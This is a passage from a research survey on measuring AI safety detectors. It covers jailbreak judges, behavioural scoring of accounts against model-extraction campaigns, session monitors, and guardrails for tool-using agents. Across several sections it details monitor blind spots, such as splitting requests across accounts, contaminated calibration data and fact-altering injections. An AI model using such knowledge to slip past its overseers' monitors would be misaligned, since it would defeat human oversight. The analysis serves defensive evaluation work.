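| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 52.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2 | 7.4 | 54.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 14.2 | 52.0 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 17.9 | 58.9 | 35.1 |
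| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 34.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of Gemma's 900 answers as compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bin Safi's reference judge, labelled 128 of them as compliant. Of those 128, Llama labelled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. A study that used only Llama as its judge could have reported that Gemma was safe against all nine attacks.

Overall agreement overstates Llama's reliability as a judge. Llama gave the same label as Gemini to 78.0% of Gemma's answers, but Gemini labelled 71.6% of them as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with Gemini almost as often.

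The small judges missed nearly all the compliant answers written as fiction or as accounts of the past. Bin Safi suspects that the wording of the categories caused this, because the definition of "evasive" mentions fiction and educational overviews. A small model limited to a one-word verdict may classify an answer by its form and ignore its content. The experiment didn't test other wordings or a simple choice between success and failure, so the same models might do better with a different prompt. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

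The problem recurred with new requests, with a third attacked model, Phi-4-mini, and with a small judge from a fourth company, Mistral. When Bin Safi left out the three small judges, the highest compliance rate on each set of answers was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest. With them included, it was at least 22 times the lowest nonzero rate.

Bin Safi proposes a check that needs no human labels and compares how often each judge uses each category. If one judge uses a category for at least 10% of answers, the check flags any judge that uses it no more than a third as often. A revised version ignores judges that do no better than always choosing the most common label. It also compares each judge with the second-highest count, so that a single judge that overuses a category can't determine the cut-off. On Gemma's answers, the second-highest count of compliance was 164, so the cut-off was about 55.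 The check flagged Llama-3.1-8B (0 answers labelled as compliance), Gemma-2-9B (8) and Qwen3-8B (51), but not Llama-3.3-70B (67).

The check is easy to run and would have caught the worst failures here, but it detects disagreement between judges, so it would not reveal successes that every judge missed. The cut-off of one third is also arbitrary, and Qwen3-8B fell only just below it. The check did not apply to Phi-4-mini's answers because no judge labelled more than 8.6% of them as compliance, even though Llama-3.1-8B labelled only two of the reference judge's 41 successes as successes. A good defence makes successful attacks rare, so the check may not apply in studies that claim a defence works.

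Bin Safi also asked four volunteers to label samples of the answers. When weighted to represent all 900 answers, their labels imply compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 28.2% for Gemma. On the same samples, the rates were 25.4% and 23.2% according to Claude Opus 5, and 16.5% and 14.9% according to Gemini. The reference judge may therefore miss many successful attacks. These estimates are rough, because the interval for Gemma runs from 18.8% to 40.8% and the volunteers used slightly different categories from the judges.

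### Are newer models better judges?

The Claude Opus 5 result suggests that a strong recent model can estimate a success rate well. Mu also reports a favourable result for JADES, which judged 92.3% of 400 human-labelled answers correctly, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. JADES and four of the other five methods in that comparison used the same 2026 model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B without the usual safety training, so that it wouldn't refuse to read harmful text.

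JADES did even better on a second set of 330 answers with no refusals. It judged 95.2% of them correctly, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%, while always answering "failed" would have been right for 78%. This is good evidence that removing the easy refusals isn't enough to reduce judges to guessing. But all the answers came from GPT-4o mini, and none were chosen because they had misled another judge.

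Accuracy depended on the method as well as the model. On the second set, JailbreakBench's single verdict was right 85.5% of the time, with a precision of 64.7%, although it used the same Qwen model. *JailMeter* (2026) introduced that set and reported 97.27% accuracy for its own judge, but JADES beat JailMeter on it in Mu's test. The change of underlying model may explain part of the difference, but the result is another reason to distrust developers' rankings of their own judges.

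A newer model isn't always a better judge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared three judges with human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 93% of the labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 91% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 with only 82%. All three used the instructions already chosen for GPT-4o-mini, which may have favoured that model.

The strongest models can also miss the same harmful answers as a weaker judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examines whether automated safety judges can supply the feedback used to train other models. Its 200 human-labelled answers include ten harmful ones that a weaker judge confidently missed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, and it was the same one. As in the coin-flip study, these cases were selected because a judge had failed on them, so they don't show how often either model misses harmful answers in general.

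On answers in the study's uncertain range, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful answers and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on eight of the 200 answers. A researcher could therefore use a stronger model to review uncertain cases, but people would still need to check a sample of the cases that a judge considers clear.

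Human labels contain mistakes too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a second review of 84 answers on which its judge and the original labeller disagreed. Human reviewers who saw neither verdict sided with the judge on 16 of its 74 apparent misses and two of its ten apparent false alarms. Like HaloGuard's review of benchmark labels, this review could not find mistakes that both sides had made.

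### Similar totals can hide disagreements

A judge can report nearly the right success rate and still be wrong about many answers, because false successes and missed successes offset each other. In Mu's second set, people counted 73 successes. The published rates imply that JailbreakBench's method counted 85, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. Its total was therefore off by only 12, although it mislabelled 48 answers. The resulting success rate would be accurate enough for many purposes, but a detector trained on the method's labels would be trained on all 48 errors.

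Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used GPT-4o to judge answers in ten languages. They checked it by comparing its totals with those of human labellers on 300 answers. People labelled 164 safe and 136 unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150 safe and 150 unsafe. They describe this as high agreement, with a discrepancy of 4.6%.

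These totals can't show how often GPT-4o and the people agreed. They disagreed on at least 14 answers, which would happen if GPT-4o called unsafe all 136 answers that people did, plus 14 more. They could have disagreed on as many as 286, if GPT-4o called those 136 answers safe and 150 others unsafe. Agreement could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It is probably near the top of that range, but only a comparison of individual answers could confirm this.

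Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of 3,150 answers from one model, and report that the shares labelled unsafe differed by only 1.93 percentage points. Unsafe answers were uncommon, so Claude still counted about 15% more successful attacks than GPT-4o (478 against 417). In Korean, Claude counted 49 and GPT-4o counted 34. These figures are again totals, so the two judges may have disagreed about many more answers than the differences between their counts.

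Two judges can report the same number of successes while disagreeing about which attacks succeeded. In one set of 900 answers in Bin Safi's data, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled 101 as successes, but only 80 answers appeared in both sets. One judge's labels can also change between runs with little effect on the total. When Gemini labelled Qwen2.5's answers three times, its votes differed on 12.1% of them, but the overall compliance rate varied by only 0.4 percentage points.

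A study that publishes human checks should therefore report how many answers fall into each combination of human and judge labels. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) comes close to this. The best judge in that survey, which combines several model calls for each answer, differed from the human success rate by 0.34 percentage points and had an F1 of 0.99, so it must have been right about nearly all the individual successes. Without the F1, the small difference in success rates would have been weak evidence that the judge was reliable. Llama Guard's success rate was off by 8.33 points and JailJudge's by 8.00.

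## What can behavioural scores detect across accounts and sessions?

Behavioural scores can detect repetition and coordination across accounts and sessions that no single message shows. A detector that reads one message at a time can't recognise an attack in which every message looks harmless, as the data-analyst prompt did in the extraction campaigns against Claude.

### How a score is built

A developer first chooses whether to score sessions, accounts, groups of linked accounts or windows of traffic. A session is one continuous conversation or task, and a session score can detect a harmful goal that a user has split into several requests. An account score also covers the account's earlier sessions. A score for linked accounts combines events from accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. A traffic window is a batch of requests that may come from many customers.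 Scoring windows can reveal a campaign before anyone has worked out which accounts belong to it, but a flag on a window doesn't identify the attacker.

The developer then chooses signals, such as the request rate, the number of refusals and the number of near-duplicate requests. The first two are simple counts. For the third, an encoder turns each request into a list of numbers called an embedding. Requests with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so software counts the pairs that are closer than some limit. All three signals can have innocent explanations. A company that sorts 5,000 invoices overnight sends near-duplicates at a high rate, and a novelist writing about a poisoning may get several refusals.

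Zhang and colleagues list further records that an operator could keep, including how far a request's embedding is from those of past harmless requests and whether a user repeatedly tries to get around refusals. Their position paper, which covers 14 categories of threat, proposes what to record but provides no evidence of how accurate a score built from those records would be.

There are three common ways to combine signals:

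- **Rules** set fixed conditions, such as more than 1,000 requests in an hour from an account less than a day old. Staff can easily explain the resulting flags to a customer.
- **A trained model** learns a weight for each signal from accounts that people have labelled as honest or abusive. If the labels come from past bans, the model also learns the mistakes in those bans.
- **Distance from normal behaviour** needs no examples of attacks, but it measures how unusual an account is, which is different from how harmful it is.

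One common distance is named after the statistician Mahalanobis. If x is the account's list of signals, μ the average list for normal accounts and Σ a table of how the signals vary together, the distance D satisfies

D<sup>2</sup> = (x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ).

Suppose normal accounts average 40 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and two refusals a day, with a standard deviation of one. An account with 100 requests and five refusals in a day is three standard deviations above average on both. If the two signals are uncorrelated, D is 4.2. If busy accounts usually get more refusals, with a correlation of 0.8, D is 3.2, because five refusals are much less surprising from an account that made 100 requests.

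The last step is to set a threshold. As with a classifier, the right threshold depends on what the operator does with a flag.

### Three flags in 20 messages

Even a crude rule can turn a weak message classifier into a much better account detector. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of a harmless user's messages and 20% of an attacker's, and that the flags are independent. The chance of at least three flags in 20 messages is

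1 − Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>2</sup> C(20, k) p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>20−k</sup>,

where p is the chance of a flag on one message and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from 20. For the attacker this comes to about 79%, and for the harmless user about 0.7%. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, about 10% of the accounts flagged by this rule are attackers' accounts. A rule that acted on a single message would have a precision of about 1%.

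The exact number of flags carries more information than the rule uses. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker by ten (20% divided by 2%), and each unflagged message multiplies them by 0.82 (80% divided by 98%). With the same base rate of one in 1,000, an account with exactly three flags in 20 messages has a 3% chance of being an attacker's. With four flags the chance is 28%, and with five it is 83%. An operator could review accounts with three flags and consider suspending those with five. A threshold of five flags would catch only 37% of attackers, but it would flag only about four harmless users in 100,000.

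This calculation does not hold for a security researcher whose messages resemble an attacker's. If the classifier also flags 20% of her messages, she has the same 79% chance as an attacker of reaching three flags, and collecting more messages will push her score further towards that of an attacker. If one honest user in 100 is like her, the share of honest accounts flagged rises from 0.7% to 1.5%, and just over half of the wrongly flagged accounts belong to researchers.

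Flags within one conversation are also rarely independent. A classifier that rereads the whole conversation at every turn may react to the same quoted email each time, so one mistake can produce three flags. Counting flagged sessions, or flags on different subjects, would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help the researcher, whose work produces new alarming messages every day. She needs other evidence in her favour, such as verified employment.

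### New accounts and linked accounts

A behavioural score has little evidence to use when an account is new. After only five messages, the attacker in the example has a 6% chance of having collected three flags. If the attacker spreads 20 messages evenly over four accounts, the chance that at least one account reaches three flags is about 21%, compared with 79% if one account sends all 20. If the operator recognises that the four accounts belong to one actor and counts their flags together, the chance returns to 79%.

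Linking accounts can also cause errors. Suppose an operator links ten honest colleagues because they pay with the same company card. If they send 200 messages between them and the rule still requires only three flags, the group has a 76% chance of triggering it. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of messages. Even with a suitable threshold, if one colleague did misuse the system, that could count against the other nine.

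Until an account has a history, the operator has to rely mostly on how it was created and paid for, or limit what it can do. Neither treats honest new users well. A class of students who sign up on the same morning from the same school network looks much like a batch of fraudulent accounts, and a usage cap applies equally to both.

### A test on windows of traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a distance score on windows of 1,500 requests. The score compares the overall mix of meanings in a window with that of past harmless traffic. It uses only the text of the requests and needs no examples of attacks.

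The detector works in four steps:

1. Turn past harmless requests into embeddings.
2. Draw many pairs of batches from the harmless requests, measure the difference between the two batches in each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these differences.
3. When a new window arrives, measure its difference from 20 batches of harmless requests and take the average.
4. Flag the window if the average is above the threshold.

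The measure of difference is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If k(a, b) is the similarity of two embeddings, x and x′ are different requests in the new window, and y and y′ are different harmless requests, then

MMD<sup>2</sup> = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Suppose harmless requests have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. In an ordinary window, the requests are also about 0.30 similar to one another and to the harmless ones, so the result is near zero. A repetitive window can raise the result even if no single request looks strange. If its requests have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another and 0.35 to the harmless ones, the result is 0.60 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.35), or 0.20.

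Liu and colleagues paired requests from four published families of extraction attack with normal requests, making 14 combinations. The attack requests were medical questions, prompts in the style of a reading-comprehension test, and text derived from Wikipedia. Most of the normal requests came from datasets for the attacked model's task, such as judging film reviews. Some windows of requests contained only extraction requests, while others mixed them with harmless ones. The researchers also adapted six earlier detectors to use the same embeddings and calibration on harmless data. PRADA, SEAT and CAP come from research on extraction, DATE detects unusual text, and the other two measure how far an input is from familiar data.

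The table shows the percentage of windows flagged, averaged over the 14 combinations and three runs.

| Detector | Harmless windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | All extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
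| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

At 10% extraction, MMD outperforms every other detector while raising far fewer false alarms. At 5% extraction, Mahalanobis distance detects more than MMD but flags one harmless window in seven, and the table doesn't show which would detect more at the same false-positive rate.

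MMD flagged 0.3% of harmless windows, although a threshold at the 95th percentile might be expected to flag about 5%. This is probably because the calibration uses single comparisons, while the live score averages 20 of them, which makes extreme values rarer. The other detectors' thresholds also came from harmless data, but their false-positive rates were above 5%. Operators therefore have to measure the false-positive rate on separate harmless traffic rather than infer it from the chosen percentile.

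The results support scoring many requests together. When Liu and colleagues used DATE in its original form to score single extraction requests, its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. On five of the combinations, MMD caught 74.4% of windows in which 5% of requests were extraction requests when each window held 1,500 requests, but only 1.2% when each held 100. The extraction campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a window of 1,500 would usually have to combine several accounts.

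### What the extraction test leaves open

The false-positive rate of 0.3% applies to random batches of the same kind of harmless text that the detector was calibrated on. An honest customer's traffic can look very different from such a batch. For example, a clinic that uses a model only to summarise patient letters would differ sharply from the average customer, and the test includes no customers like this. The rate is therefore more relevant to pooled traffic than to individual accounts. It also rests on less data than the number of windows suggests. Fifty separate windows of 1,500 requests would require 75,000 held-out requests for each combination, which is more than some of the datasets contain, so the harmless windows must share many requests.

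Extraction requests are hard to detect in pooled traffic because they are diluted by harmless ones. A service with a million requests would have about 667 windows of 1,500 requests each, and a false-positive rate of 0.3% would produce only two false flags. But if extraction made up 0.1% of the traffic and was spread evenly, each window would contain one or two extraction requests, far below the 75 in the hardest windows that Liu and colleagues tested. Even if one of those hardest windows were correctly flagged, staff would have to find the 75 extraction requests among 1,425 harmless ones.

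The detector also depends on clean historical data. Liu and colleagues added extraction requests to the data assumed to be harmless and recalibrated the detector. When extraction requests made up 1% of that data, detection of windows with 5% extraction fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, detection fell to 0.3%, and the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows because clean traffic was now unusual compared with the contaminated data. An operator that has missed a long-running campaign may have this problem without knowing it.

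Attackers who adapted to the detector lowered its detection rate only moderately in the one setting tested. With 5% extraction, the rate fell from 84% to 78% or 70%, depending on the adaptation, and it stayed at 100% once extraction reached 10%. Adapting also reduced the accuracy of the copied model from 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues caution that stronger attackers could do better and that real traffic changes over time, which would make an old threshold unreliable.

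### Following a session to the moment of harm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors, which are detectors that follow a single session and read the conversation between a user and an AI agent as it develops. Most are general-purpose models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10 at each step, and a session is flagged the first time a rating reaches the threshold.

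The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic conversations. Of these, 1,165 test decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each seem innocent. Half of those 1,165 are harmless counterparts. Another 582 mix harmless requests into the attacks. In 1,644 more, the agent starts to go along with the attack and then refuses. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injections hidden in tool results.

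Pramod and colleagues also measured when flags arrived. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In their example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 would be in time. One at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft, and one at message 1 would interrupt a user before anything harmful had happened.

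The table gives results for four of the 17 monitor configurations, all run on Google's Gemma 4 model. Detection rates are for a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The "in time" column shows the share of harmful sessions whose first flag fell inside the harm window, with the threshold chosen separately to maximise that share.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposition | Detected | In time | AUC, injection |
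|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Suspicious quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

Comparing the first and third rows best shows what conversation history adds, because both monitors judge the agent's action. Reading the whole conversation cut the share of decomposition attacks missed from 21.6% to 5.7%. This is good evidence for session-level detection, though a false-positive rate of 10% is too high for most automatic responses. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, about 99% of the third monitor's flags would be wrong.

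Most flags outside the harm window came too early. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Only one had no harmful content before it. An operator that sends flags to a human reviewer might welcome such a warning, but an operator that ends the session would be stopping people before the agent had done anything wrong. Counting flags up to four messages early as timely raised the in-time share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors shown.

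The AUC of 0.521 on injections is less bad than it looks, because the harmless cases contain the same malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. A monitor that flags the instruction in every case has found an attack each time, yet about a third of its flags count as errors. Such a monitor scores poorly because it doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, not because it misses attacks.

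Whether a flagged refusal is a false positive also depends on the definition used. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of sessions with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. An operator deciding whether to keep a customer might count them as correct, since the user did attempt something harmful.

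One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tool results needed to complete the conversations, so the monitors may have learned nothing about how real attackers and customers write. Monitors built on other models partly tested whether Gemma was just recognising its own text. Language models also marked the first harmful step in the decomposition attacks, and two of them chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of 40 cases. The thresholds slightly inflate the results. When Pramod and colleagues set them on separate data, the share of decomposition attacks caught in time fell by about 12 points on average for the Gemma monitors. The benchmark contains no account histories, so it can't measure how well a score would track someone across sessions.

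### What laboratories have found

Laboratories have account histories, but they mostly publish the cases they found. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the coordination harder to see. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also switch to new models, so that alone would be weak evidence.

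A larger set of cases followed in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' questions to Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba didn't respond when CNBC asked about Anthropic's accusations.

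Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described two of the warning signs to CNBC, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. One is an account that sends thousands of requests when a few dozen would be normal, and the other is many new accounts appearing at once. Some groups pay with stolen cards. Klein said that stopping the practice completely is very hard but slowing it is worthwhile.

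None of these cases gives a detection rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many campaigns Anthropic missed. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges exceed the 16 million attributed to all three companies in February, but the increase could reflect more extraction, better detection or both. Anthropic describes the September cases as notable and novel rather than typical, so they don't show what most misuse looks like.

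### Percentages that aren't error rates for accounts

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published percentages about their newer defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests a fall of around 90–99% in the data that extractors harvest. An estimate like this can include only extraction that somebody has recognised, so a campaign that went unnoticed both before and after the change wouldn't affect it.

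Anthropic also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes this figure to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's written reasoning. The figure doesn't cover the account bans Anthropic also uses, and neither report gives the classifier's miss rate. If the rate applies to individual requests, the classifier could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million harmless requests. Anthropic's measures against persistent abusers include usage caps and charges for blocked queries, so a customer mistaken for an abuser might pay for queries that were never answered.

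OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of classifiers, technical restrictions and investigations of coordinated activity. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. This is a large improvement in resistance to one kind of attack, but the test didn't measure detection, because an attack can fail undetected if the model doesn't reveal its reasoning. It also didn't measure how the safeguards affect honest accounts.

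### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals twice a year. The latest counts come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. Earlier counts come from Anthropic (February 2025), Anthropic (August 2025) and Anthropic's January 2026 edition. The appeal counts for late 2025 come secondhand from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts.

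| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | Not given here | Not given here |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The counts don't show why, but there may have been more fraudulent accounts, more users or stricter detection. One network can run 20,000 accounts, so the number of people involved could be far smaller than 11.4 million. The rise in successful appeals could mean that more bans were mistaken or that reviewers became more lenient.

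If every overturned ban was a mistake and the appeals concerned bans from the same period, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because 96.5% of banned accounts didn't appeal. If those accounts were wrongly banned as often as the ones that did, the total would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That estimate is probably too high, since someone who runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users don't appeal either, so wrongful bans probably outnumber the 42,000 successful appeals.

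These shares describe the bans, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that are wrongly banned. Calculating that rate requires the total number of honest accounts, which the transparency page doesn't give. For example, 42,000 wrongful bans would be 0.04% of 100 million honest accounts but 0.4% of 10 million. The bans also cover more than attacks. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, registration from an unsupported country and breaches of the terms of service as grounds, so the total might include travellers' accounts as well as criminals'. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions classifiers and action against accounts but gives no error rate for either.

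None of these documents from Anthropic or OpenAI gives a false-positive or false-negative rate for account bans, or the number of safety researchers suspended. Safety researchers may send jailbreaks as part of their work, and they face a particular difficulty because fraudsters have posed as them. Anthropic has tightened its checks on security research programmes, one of the routes that extractors exploited.

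A ban can also be hard to correct when the customer doesn't know the reason. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an apparently unverified online complaint from April 2026, a customer says their whole organisation lost access. The customer wonders whether conversations about fertiliser, satellites or other farming matters were to blame, and says that administrators could no longer see the organisation's usage or bills. If the account is accurate, staff couldn't have known which subjects to avoid or what evidence to put in an appeal.

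### Privacy

A behavioural score can use only data the operator has kept. Longer histories and more identifiers make it easier to link accounts, but they also give the operator a more detailed record of every honest customer. These records can identify individuals. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched details attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, so a mistaken link could affect a customer on another service.

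Investigations can also involve people who have never opened an account. The Free Press Journal reports that Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers didn't know their questions were going to Claude. The material that reached Anthropic included working login details for a Russian government database and documents from a Chinese police system. One user, whom Anthropic judged probably linked to China's army, had asked whether a person followed across hundreds of street cameras was behaving abnormally. Anthropic described these exchanges in its public report. The relaying companies had exposed the data, but Anthropic's staff had to examine some of it to find out what was happening.

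Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that false positives may send harmless conversations to human reviewers. An operator can reduce this intrusion by calculating scores from request counts, payment details and embeddings, and reading the text only after a flag. The detector that Liu and colleagues tested could work this way, since it compares embeddings and needs no names. But embeddings still contain information about what people wrote, and a reviewer will usually need to read the messages to tell a security researcher from an attacker.

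## How well do detectors protect agents that use tools?

Account histories don't help much when the attacker has no account. Strangers write much of the text that an agent reads in emails and web pages, and anyone who knows the user's email address can add to it. If a detector finds an injection in an email, the account holder is the victim, so the flag isn't evidence against them or a reason to ban them.

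A detector that protects an agent also has to act before the tool runs, because an agent that follows an injected instruction may forward a private file before it writes any answer. With a chat assistant, an output classifier can still withhold the answer after a jailbreak has worked.

### One sentence in three places

Suppose a choir secretary uses an agent with access to her email and calendar. The sentence "Please move Thursday's rehearsal to Friday and let everyone know" could reach the agent in several ways.

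| The secretary's request | Where the sentence appears | Should the agent move the rehearsal? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence itself | In the chat | Yes |
| "Summarise my unread emails" | In an email from Maria, a singer | No |
| "Do what Maria asks about the rehearsal" | In Maria's email | Yes |

A detector that reads only the sentence has to give it the same label each time, so it will be wrong at least once. More training wouldn't help, because the sentence doesn't contain the information the detector needs, which is who wrote it and what the secretary asked for.

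Evidence of an attack may also lie in a sequence of actions. Opening the list of singers' addresses and sending an email each look harmless alone, but if the agent does both when asked for a summary, something has probably gone wrong.

### What the detectors compare

The simplest approach is to scan each tool result with a classifier or a live judge before the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking for commands, unexpected fields and sudden changes to a document. A scanner that doesn't receive the user's request can't distinguish the cases in the second and third rows of the table. Ordinary classifiers also miss many indirect injections. In Fomin's comparison, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of them.

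Another approach is to compare the agent's next action with the user's task. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guardrail that receives the proposed action a, the history H and the user's request u. It writes a short analysis r and then predicts whether the request is harmful (h), whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party (v), and whether the action is safe (y):

P(y, v, h, r | a, H, u).

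In the second row of the table, the request for a summary is harmless, but the plan to move the rehearsal comes from Maria's email. Predicting h and v separately helps the operator tell a malicious user from a user under attack.

This comparison fails when an attacker gives the agent false information without changing its task. If a forged email gives the wrong date for the hall booking, the agent will move the rehearsal as the secretary asked, but to the wrong day. The detector will not flag the action because it matches her request. Pramod and colleagues distinguish this kind of injection from those that give the agent a new task, and their benchmark covers only the second kind.

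Other detectors classify the whole sequence of actions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes one of them, AgentDoG, as a guardrail trained to assess and diagnose an agent's full record. A verdict on a finished record comes too late to prevent harm, so a detector meant to block actions has to run repeatedly as the record grows. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, rereading the whole record at every step means processing about 1.3 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for reading each step once. Software can reduce the difference by reusing some of the earlier computation.

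### TraceSafe: 20 detectors on unfinished tasks

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen prompted general-purpose models and seven specialised guardrails as detectors on records of agents partway through a task. The test is unrelated to TRACE, which compared 18 guardrails on prompts and answers.

The researchers had five models carry out tasks from a public test of tool use and kept only the records in which every step was correct. Software then inserted one fault into a copy of a record and cut the copy off at that point. A detector received the user's request, the available tools and the steps so far, and had to label the record. Because the software placed each fault, the researchers knew exactly where it was without needing a model judge.

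There are 12 kinds of fault, with about 90 records of each. Two are prompt injections, placed in a tool's result or its description, and three are leaks of private data. The other seven are mostly ordinary defects, such as a tool call with an invented value, which a guardrail built to detect attacks could reasonably ignore. The table therefore covers only the injections and the harmless records. All figures are percentages.

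| Detector | Question | Injections in results missed | Injections in descriptions missed | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 guardrail, 8B | Safe or unsafe? | 97.6 | 96.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Safe or unsafe? | 96.4 | 98.9 | 1.2 |
| Granite 3.3 guardrail, 8B | Safe or unsafe? | 91.5 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Granite 3.3 guardrail, 8B | Same, with a list of risks | 14.6 | 80.5 | 13.9 |
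| GPT-5 mini | Safe or unsafe? | 0 | 21.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Same, with a list of risks | 0 | 41.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Safe or unsafe? | 0 | 15.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Harmless, or which of four kinds of risk? | 0 | 41.6 | 16.0 |

Without a list of risks in the prompt, the specialised guardrails in the table passed nearly everything and the general-purpose models flagged nearly all of it, so neither group is much use to an operator. Granite's improvement with the list suggests that it could recognise injections in tool results but didn't classify them as unsafe until the prompt listed them. Its false-positive rate also rose about elevenfold, so part of the gain came from flagging more content overall.

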